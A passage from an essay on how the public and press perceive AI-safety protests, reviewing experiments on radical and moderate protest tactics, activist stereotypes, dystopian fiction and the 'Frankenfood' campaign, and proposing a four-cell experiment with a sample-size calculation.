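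The other attack took place in Montreal in September. About ten people smashed the windows of the building that houses Mila, Quebec's AI institute, and sprayed graffiti on its walls, including "burn the data centers". They also vandalised a nearby AI company's building. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* that the police questioned a 25-year-old woman found near the scene and released her without conditions.

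Wilkins began the article with "anxiety over an AI doomsday reaching a fever pitch", which implied a motive for the attack that the evidence does not support. The graffiti he quoted was about data centres, and he went on to describe the attack as part of the popular backlash against them. The police account does not mention extinction. Mila would also be a strange target for people who fear extinction, because the institute's founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning about it.

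*'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports that some experts on extremism put part of the blame on AI's promoters, because they think talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. If the danger lies in telling people that nobody can stop AI, a movement that tells them they can stop it might even reduce the risk of violence. However, the article's illustration shows demonstrators in Frederick, Maryland, whom the caption describes only as protesting against AI, and readers could easily take them for the extremists in the headline.

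The authorities can blur the same line when they describe a blockade. Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher from Berkeley, refused to get up when the police cleared a blockade that she and two other Stop AI members had organised at OpenAI's entrance. In 2026 she became the first person sentenced to jail for protesting against AI, according to *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* (Holdo, 2026). The district attorney said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end".

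Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, called the trial farcical. He contrasted the jailed teacher with chief executives who remain free although they say their products might cause human extinction. The teacher had sat in a doorway. The prosecutor saw her as a danger to the public, while Tegmark saw her as someone events may prove right. Holdo, who has written a book defending disruptive protest, sided with Tegmark.

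### What readers make of it

News coverage shows how journalists and critics interpret the protests, but not whether their audiences accept those interpretations. Kahan and colleagues found that people with different outlooks saw different events in the same protest video, so even a plain report of a hunger strike could remind one reader of Gandhi and another of Heaven's Gate. McLeod and Detenber's experiment suggests that slanted coverage influences viewers, but it used television coverage of anarchists, about whom viewers probably had firmer opinions than they have about PauseAI.

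There seems to be no published survey of how readers took any of these reports, and no systematic analysis of the comments underneath them. The available evidence is anecdotal. Wennerberg, who believes that AI safety researchers are sincere, wrote that very few people outside their small circle take them seriously. But he formed that impression when the people around him were mostly critics of the technology industry.

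One reader who commented on Transformer's article expected a mass movement driven less by fear of "rogue AI" than by people's sense that they can no longer predict or influence the systems they depend on. The reader explicitly set aside the film image and compared the movement to an industrial-era labour revolt. People who comment on a newsletter about AI are hardly typical, though.

Researchers could learn more by comparing comments on a report that has already reached two audiences. A member of Free Republic, a conservative American forum, reposted the opening of Pho's Mission Local article about the blockade under its original headline. Mission Local's readers are mostly San Franciscans, unlike the forum's. Researchers could count how often each group's comments mention killer robots, cults, hippies or paid protesters. Commenters are angrier than most readers and less likely to mention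 Gandhi, but the two groups would at least be reacting to the same words.

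## What do studies of radical tactics predict for a cause people already have images of?

Researchers have tested radical tactics mostly on causes that nearly everyone has heard of, such as animal rights and climate change. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on radical protest about AI. The existing studies are still useful because they show whether a protest people dislike reduces support for the protesters, for moderate groups with the same cause, or for the cause itself.

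### Moderate groups can gain while radicals lose

Simpson and colleagues ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total. In the first experiment, everyone read about two animal rights groups. Some read that the first group held peaceful marches and teach-ins, while others read that it blocked traffic, doused meat lorries with blood and entrails, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. Everyone then read about the same moderate group, which sang, chanted and gave speeches outside factory farms.

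People supported the moderate group slightly more if they had just read about the radical tactics (5.25, compared with 5.01). In the second experiment, on climate change, the radicals damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. On a wider scale, support for the moderate group was 73.15 among people who read about these tactics and 69.31 among those who read about peaceful ones. In both experiments the gain was about 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle to just above 55% of people.

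Radical groups lost more support than moderate groups gained. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, or about half a standard deviation. Radical demands reduced support even more, from 4.46 for a group that wanted kinder farming to 2.53 for one that wanted people to stop eating animals. An AI group that demands an end to AI development might also lose more support through its demand than through a blockade, although caution about AI, unlike giving up meat, is already popular in polls.

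*The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on causes including animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to the psychology site Psyciencia. People gave less support to movements whose activists blocked highways or vandalised property, and in most of the experiments they also became less supportive of the cause. Feinberg and colleagues attributed this to weaker identification, meaning that people felt less similar to the activists and less that they belonged with them. Observers identified less with the movement because they thought the actions immoral and felt less emotional connection to it.

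The two sets of results are compatible because Feinberg and colleagues measured opinions of the movement whose activists used radical tactics, while Simpson and colleagues measured opinions of a second, more moderate group. People who hear about both a blockade and a moderate group can shift their support to the moderate group, but if they hear only about the blockade, they may turn against the movement.

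Simpson and colleagues noted that their method favoured the moderates, since people read about the two groups within minutes of each other. If months pass between a blockade and the first mention of a moderate group, the bad impression may spread to the moderates instead. They also expected the moderates' gain in support to shrink or reverse if opponents persuade the public that the two groups are one. Andreessen's label "apocalypse cult" could have that effect, because it covers researchers, lobbyists and protesters alike.

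In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) tested whether a radical wing helps or harms a movement. They measured support by asking people whether they would, for example, join a protest or give money. In their British experiment, 485 people read about two invented groups protesting because a university had cut the environmentally friendly food at its events. Support for the peaceful group was half a standard deviation higher when the other group harassed people and injured a security guard than when both were peaceful. Comparison with a peaceful group did not significantly reduce support for the violent one.

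In the American experiment, which involved 455 people and a dispute over fracking, the contrast between groups mainly hurt the radicals, whereas in the other country it had helped the moderates. The peaceful group's gain was only 0.16 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Support for the violent group, whose members rioted and vandalised the mayor's house, was 0.54 standard deviations lower beside a peaceful group than beside another violent one.

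None of these results applies directly to a hunger strike. The radicals in Simpson's and Dasch's studies used or advocated violence, or destroyed property, which is more extreme than most radical protest about AI has been. Feinberg and colleagues defined extreme actions as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both. Blockading an office fits that definition, but a hunger striker sitting outside it disrupts very little and harms only himself. A hunger strike may therefore reduce support for the movement less than these experiments suggest, and may also do less to make moderate groups look reasonable.

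### Just Stop Oil on the M25

In November 2022, activists from the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting traffic on the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing the gantries above it. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had YouGov survey the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

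A United Nations climate conference took place during the same fortnight, so the protest may not have caused the whole rise in support for Friends of the Earth. In the survey, average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points, and each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the protest didn't cause all of the rise, because growing awareness explains only about 0.02 points of the average increase of 0.06.

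Waging Nonviolence (2022) reported that support for Just Stop Oil fell over three surveys that year, until only 18.1% of respondents supported its protests. But in three surveys of about 2,000 people each that spring, Social Change Lab found no loss of support for climate policies. Jarren Nylund and colleagues in Australia found a similar split in two later studies, one with 178 psychology students. In Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), Nylund said that disruption can raise awareness and alienate people from the activists, but that his team found no evidence that it harms the wider movement or the cause.

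However, the average may hide opposite reactions. In the M25 survey, people who didn't identify much with Friends of the Earth tended to become less supportive of climate policies as they heard more about Just Stop Oil, while people who identified with it strongly tended to become more supportive. The trend was weak and could be due to chance. If AI protests had this effect, they could cause the partisan split that some campaigners fear.

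Two studies that found benefits for moderates share an author, Brent Simpson. He worked on the 2022 experiments and on the journal version of the M25 study, *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024). The experiments by Dasch and colleagues are therefore a valuable check by a different team.

James Ozden, another of those authors, objected to *The Activist's Dilemma* on different grounds. In his critique, *Feinberg et al., 2020*, he argued that an experiment shows everyone the protest, whereas in real life a radical protest reaches far more people than a moderate one. Suppose that a quiet rally reaches 10,000 people and makes each of them 2 points more favourable to the cause, while a blockade reaches a million and makes each 0.1 points more favourable. The blockade then does five times as much good in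 total. (All these figures are invented.)

Ozden's argument fails if each viewer becomes even slightly less favourable, because reaching more people then loses more support. The argument works best for causes that need attention more than approval. AI risk may be one, because the public pays it little attention.

### How familiar were these causes?

None of these researchers varied how familiar the cause was, so their results cannot show whether images that people already hold soften the effect of a protest. The participants did differ in what they probably knew beforehand:

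| Study | Cause | What participants probably knew |
|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues | Animal rights; climate change | The causes, but not the groups |
| Feinberg and colleagues | Several, including abortion | The causes, often with firm opinions |
| Dasch and colleagues, Britain | Food at one university | Environmentalism, but not the dispute |
| Dasch and colleagues, United States | Fracking in one county | Environmentalism, but not the groups |
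| Social Change Lab | Climate change | The cause and the radical group, which 87% had already heard of |

AI risk most resembles the rows in which people know the cause but not the groups. Social Change Lab thought that moderates might gain most in large movements, where people can easily tell them from radicals. But Simpson and colleagues got their result with groups that participants had never heard of, so people apparently don't need to know the groups in advance, as long as they hear about both moderates and radicals. Moderate AI groups could make that happen by giving reporters a statement whenever protesters block a door.

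Cathy Rogers, who also worked on the M25 study, told Transformer that AI safety might learn from the climate movement because both deal with "things which are too terrifying to contemplate". People may therefore react similarly to protests about either. But their reactions could also differ, because people know climate change largely from the news and the weather, whereas many first encountered AI catastrophe in a film. An onlooker who already suspects that AI catastrophe is a fantasy may take an odd protester as confirmation, while disliking a climate protester gives no one a reason to doubt a heatwave.

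In the American experiment, Dasch and colleagues measured one prior attitude, sympathy with environmentalism. Sympathisers supported the peaceful group 1.84 points more than a violent version of it, while people with little sympathy supported it only 0.83 points more. The stronger reaction among sympathisers looks like the opposite of cushioning, but people who care little for environmentalism had hardly any support to withdraw, and under the weighted-average model a higher initial opinion has further to fall. Sympathy also differs from familiarity, because a person can know a cause well and dislike it.

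### The activist stereotype

Nadia Bashir and colleagues at the University of Toronto studied stereotypes of activists in 2013, using environmentalism and feminism, which their participants already knew about. People described typical activists for both causes as militant and eccentric. In one experiment, participants read an article urging them to live more sustainably. Some learned that its writer staged rallies outside chemical laboratories, some learned that the writer raised money through social events, and the rest learned nothing about the writer's activism. Those who read about the rallies were the least inclined to change their habits.

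Holding rallies was enough to evoke the activist stereotype in that experiment, though rallies are not radical by the standards of Simpson's or Dasch's studies. An AI campaign that replaces blockades with marches may therefore still evoke the stereotype, as *Don't associate AI safety with activism* warned.

However, Bashir and colleagues mainly tested whether people would take an activist's advice about their own lives. They found that people avoid behaviour that might make them seem like activists. AI protesters usually ask governments and companies to act, and a voter can privately support a law without seeming like an activist. Bashir and colleagues also did not vary how well people knew the cause. If a cause is completely unfamiliar, the activist stereotype may be all that people have to go on, which is Ruthenis's worry. People who already have other images of the cause can draw on those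 too.

### Dystopian fiction can make rebellion look justified

The science-fiction schema includes rebels as well as machines. Calvert Jones and Celia Paris tested whether stories about rebellion make people more willing to accept real rebellion. They used dystopian fiction, which is set in dark, oppressive societies, and mainly *The Hunger Games*, in which a teenage girl becomes the symbol of a revolt against a brutal government. Some participants read passages and watched about 17 minutes of film clips before answering questions, while a control group went straight to the questions.

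The three experiments had 272 participants recruited online, 408 students from 28 colleges, and 293 students at one university. Jones and Paris asked how far various actions are justified "if a government is perceived as unjust", on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). These are the averages across all three experiments:

| Action | Control group | After *The Hunger Games* |
|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 74 | 73 |
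| Property damage | 28 | 34 |
| Cyber-attacks | 30 | 34 |
| Violent protest | 21 | 27 |
| Armed rebellion | 20 | 27 |

The story made people more accepting of every action except civil disobedience, the only one that involved no violence, damage or attack. Most people still gave violence a low rating after the story. In the first experiment, clips from a second dystopian series, *Divergent*, also made people more accepting of violent protest and armed rebellion.

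In the third experiment, some students instead saw news reports of violent protests in Thailand. *How Dystopian Narratives Can Incite Real-World Radicalism*, an essay in The Critical Flame, reports that the real footage had little effect. Students who saw the fiction were 7 to 8 points more willing to justify radical and violent acts than students who saw the news. This comparison is less certain than the combined result, because in that experiment alone the fiction group's ratings of particular violent acts were only about 5 points above the control group's, a difference that could be due to chance.

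People seem to have taken a lesson from a fictional revolt and applied it to real governments. These results count against the view that film images can only discredit a protest. If that were true, dystopian fiction should have made radical action seem sillier or left opinions unchanged. The results also support the possibility of vindication, in which an onlooker sees the protester as the character who turns out to be right.

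Protesters borrow from fiction. The New York Times reported in 2014 that Thai authorities had detained protesters for using the salute from *The Hunger Games*. Middlebury, an American college, describes how the Occupy movement and the hackers' collective Anonymous took the Guy Fawkes mask from *V for Vendetta*. It also notes that stories of successful resistance appeal to activists, while stories of a doomed struggle don't necessarily move people to act. The Terminator films would be useful to activists by that standard, because humanity wins. But these borrowed symbols are only evidence of what appeals to protesters, not of what bystanders think of them.

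People who approve of rebels in a story may not approve of a hunger striker outside an office. By the time the heroine of *The Hunger Games* fights back, the audience has seen a soldier whip a boy and government planes bomb a hospital, so they need no persuading that the government is evil. Someone walking past Anthropic sees an ordinary office building and has only the striker's word that there is danger inside.

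Jones and Paris also asked about a general principle, and they assumed the injustice in their question. Someone can believe that people may rebel against tyrants and still find a particular protester annoying, or not see a chatbot company as tyrannical. In the Terminator films, the heroes fight machines, while AI protesters oppose people who have families and may be friends of the onlooker.

The results in the table are also unfavourable for nonviolent campaigners, because fiction raised approval of violence and sabotage, which Stop AI and PauseAI reject, but not of civil disobedience, which Stop AI practises. A hunger strike is closer to civil disobedience than to armed rebellion, so this evidence suggests that fiction would probably do little to raise approval of it. Jones and Paris measured only what people called justified, so the three experiments do not show that fiction makes anyone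 commit violence.

This study came closer than the others to examining familiarity, because the researchers recorded who already knew *The Hunger Games*. People who knew it were 7 to 8 points more willing to justify damage and violence than people who did not, but they may also have differed in other ways, such as being younger. The clips' estimated effect was about the same in both groups. That estimate is too imprecise to be useful, because the effect among people who knew the story could have been anywhere from 10 points smaller to 14 points larger than among the others.

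### What the "Frankenfood" image did

European protests against genetically modified food show what can happen when a campaign is linked to a horror story from the start. In 1992 Paul Lewis, an English professor at Boston College, wrote to The New York Times about American plans to regulate such food. He called the food "Frankenfood" and suggested that it might be time to gather the villagers, light some torches and head for the castle. His joke gave people an image of both the food and the people protesting against it.

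Campaigners in Europe took up the word and staged theatrical protests. Some dressed as superheroes and occupied the headquarters of Monsanto, the biggest company in the industry. Others protested naked at a World Food Summit. Their cause did not fail, which suggests that a likeness to fiction and a few eccentric activists are not enough to ruin a cause.

The European campaign against genetically modified food succeeded. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Several governments banned crops that the European Union had approved, and supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their products. From the late 1990s, the EU approved no new modified crops for several years.

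The image can explain only part of this. Americans had the word before Europeans did, yet by 2018 American farmers were growing more than 70 million hectares of modified crops, compared with roughly 0.1 million in Europe. The word had also been around for four years before European opposition jumped.

Food scares fit the timing better. In March 1996, after years of official assurances that beef was safe, the British government announced that mad cow disease had probably spread to people who ate it. The first genetically modified crops reached Europe that year, and in February 1997 scientists presented Dolly the cloned sheep. Neither the disease nor the sheep had anything to do with modified maize, but shoppers had just learned that officials could be wrong about food, and similar officials were now vouching for something that sounded like Frankenstein's work. Newspapers covered the crops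 more, and more of the coverage was hostile.

**Trade interests** are another common explanation. The United States, Canada and Argentina, which exported modified crops, took the EU to the World Trade Organization in 2003. But there is little sign of an alliance between environmentalists and European farmers and companies that wanted to keep American competitors out. Large European companies also sold modified seeds, and they lobbied against the campaigners. Many farmers did oppose the crops, but so did consumer and religious groups.

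Commercial interests also helped the campaign. Modified food offered shoppers hardly any benefit, so a supermarket could drop it without losing customers. Each national government could also act alone, and several included Green politicians. Once rules differed between countries, companies had reason to prefer a single European standard, even a strict one.

AI campaigners have the ready-made image but lack most of these advantages. Many people use chatbots and would notice if they disappeared, and few politicians have campaigned for a halt. The European case shows that a protest movement can succeed when people already have a frightening fictional image of what it opposes. It is weak evidence that the image helped, because nobody compared Europeans who thought of Frankenstein with Europeans who didn't.

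### How to test film images on AI protest

An experiment could make that comparison for AI. Researchers would randomly divide participants into four groups, or cells. Half the participants would first tick the films they had seen on a list full of hostile machines, as in Young and Carpenter's study. The other half would tick films on a list of the same length with no machines in it. Within each half, some people would read about a radical protest at an AI company and the rest about a moderate one:

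| | Radical protest | Moderate protest |
|---|---|---|
| **Film prompt** | Reads about a blockade | Reads about a rally |
| **No film prompt** | Reads about a blockade | Reads about a rally |

The group's name, its demand and the length of the report would have to be identical in all four cells. Keeping the demand constant is especially important because radical demands did more damage than radical tactics in the animal rights experiment. A blockade would be a better first test than a hunger strike because earlier studies show more clearly how people react to it.

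Like Young and Carpenter's list, this one could only remind people of images they already had. The experiment would test how those images affect people who have just been reminded of them. Researchers would need to study separately how often a protest brings the images to mind without a list. Putting an unrelated task between the list and the report would make it harder for participants to guess the experiment's purpose.

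Before answering any question about support, participants would describe the protesters in their own words, as if to a friend. Two people who did not know which experimental condition each description came from would then record mentions of films or robots, cults or prophets, crazy activists, and heroes or whistleblowers. The descriptions would come first because people who have just rated the protesters two out of seven may look for a comparison that justifies the score, and would then mention a cult *because* they disliked the protest.

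The main result would be the interaction, or how much the film prompt changes the difference between reactions to the two protests. Suppose that, without the prompt, the radicals get 0.5 standard deviations less support than the moderates. If film images invite ridicule, that gap might widen to 0.7. If they cushion or vindicate the radicals, it might shrink to 0.3. The written descriptions would help to separate cushioning from vindication, since only vindication should make heroes more common in them. Ridicule could also lower support for both protests equally, leaving the gap unchanged. Researchers would then find the effect by comparing everyone who got the prompt with everyone who didn't.

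Detecting a change of 0.2 standard deviations in the gap takes a large sample. The interaction is a difference between two differences, so researchers calculate it from four averages. If each cell has n people and the standard deviation is 1, each average has a variance (squared uncertainty) of 1/n. The four variances add up to 4/n, and the standard error, the typical size of a chance error, is the square root of that:

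standard error = 2/√n

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors. That is 1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance (the power). So:

0.2 = 2.8 × 2/√n

√n = 5.6/0.2 = 28

n = 784

With 784 people in each of four cells, the study would need 3,136 participants. Finding an ordinary difference of 0.2 between two groups would take only a quarter as many. Researchers would also need to recruit extra people to allow for careless participants. Dasch and colleagues excluded 9% of their participants in Britain and 15% in the United States. At the higher rate, researchers would need to recruit about 3,700 people.

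A study of that size is feasible, since Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) questioned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy for an experiment on AI as a political issue. But a change of 0.2 may be optimistic. If the film prompt changed the gap by only 0.14, the size of the moderates' gain in Simpson's experiments, each of the four groups would need 1,600 people, or 6,400 in total. A small study that found no effect would therefore be weak evidence that film images don't matter.

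Researchers could also ask the same participants how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and how highly they rank AI among political issues. They could invite participants to sign a real petition, because people who change their minds do not always act on it. A week later, they could describe a moderate AI safety group to everyone. If people who had read about the blockade then liked that group less than the other participants did, the gain in Simpson's experiments may have depended on reading about both groups in one sitting.
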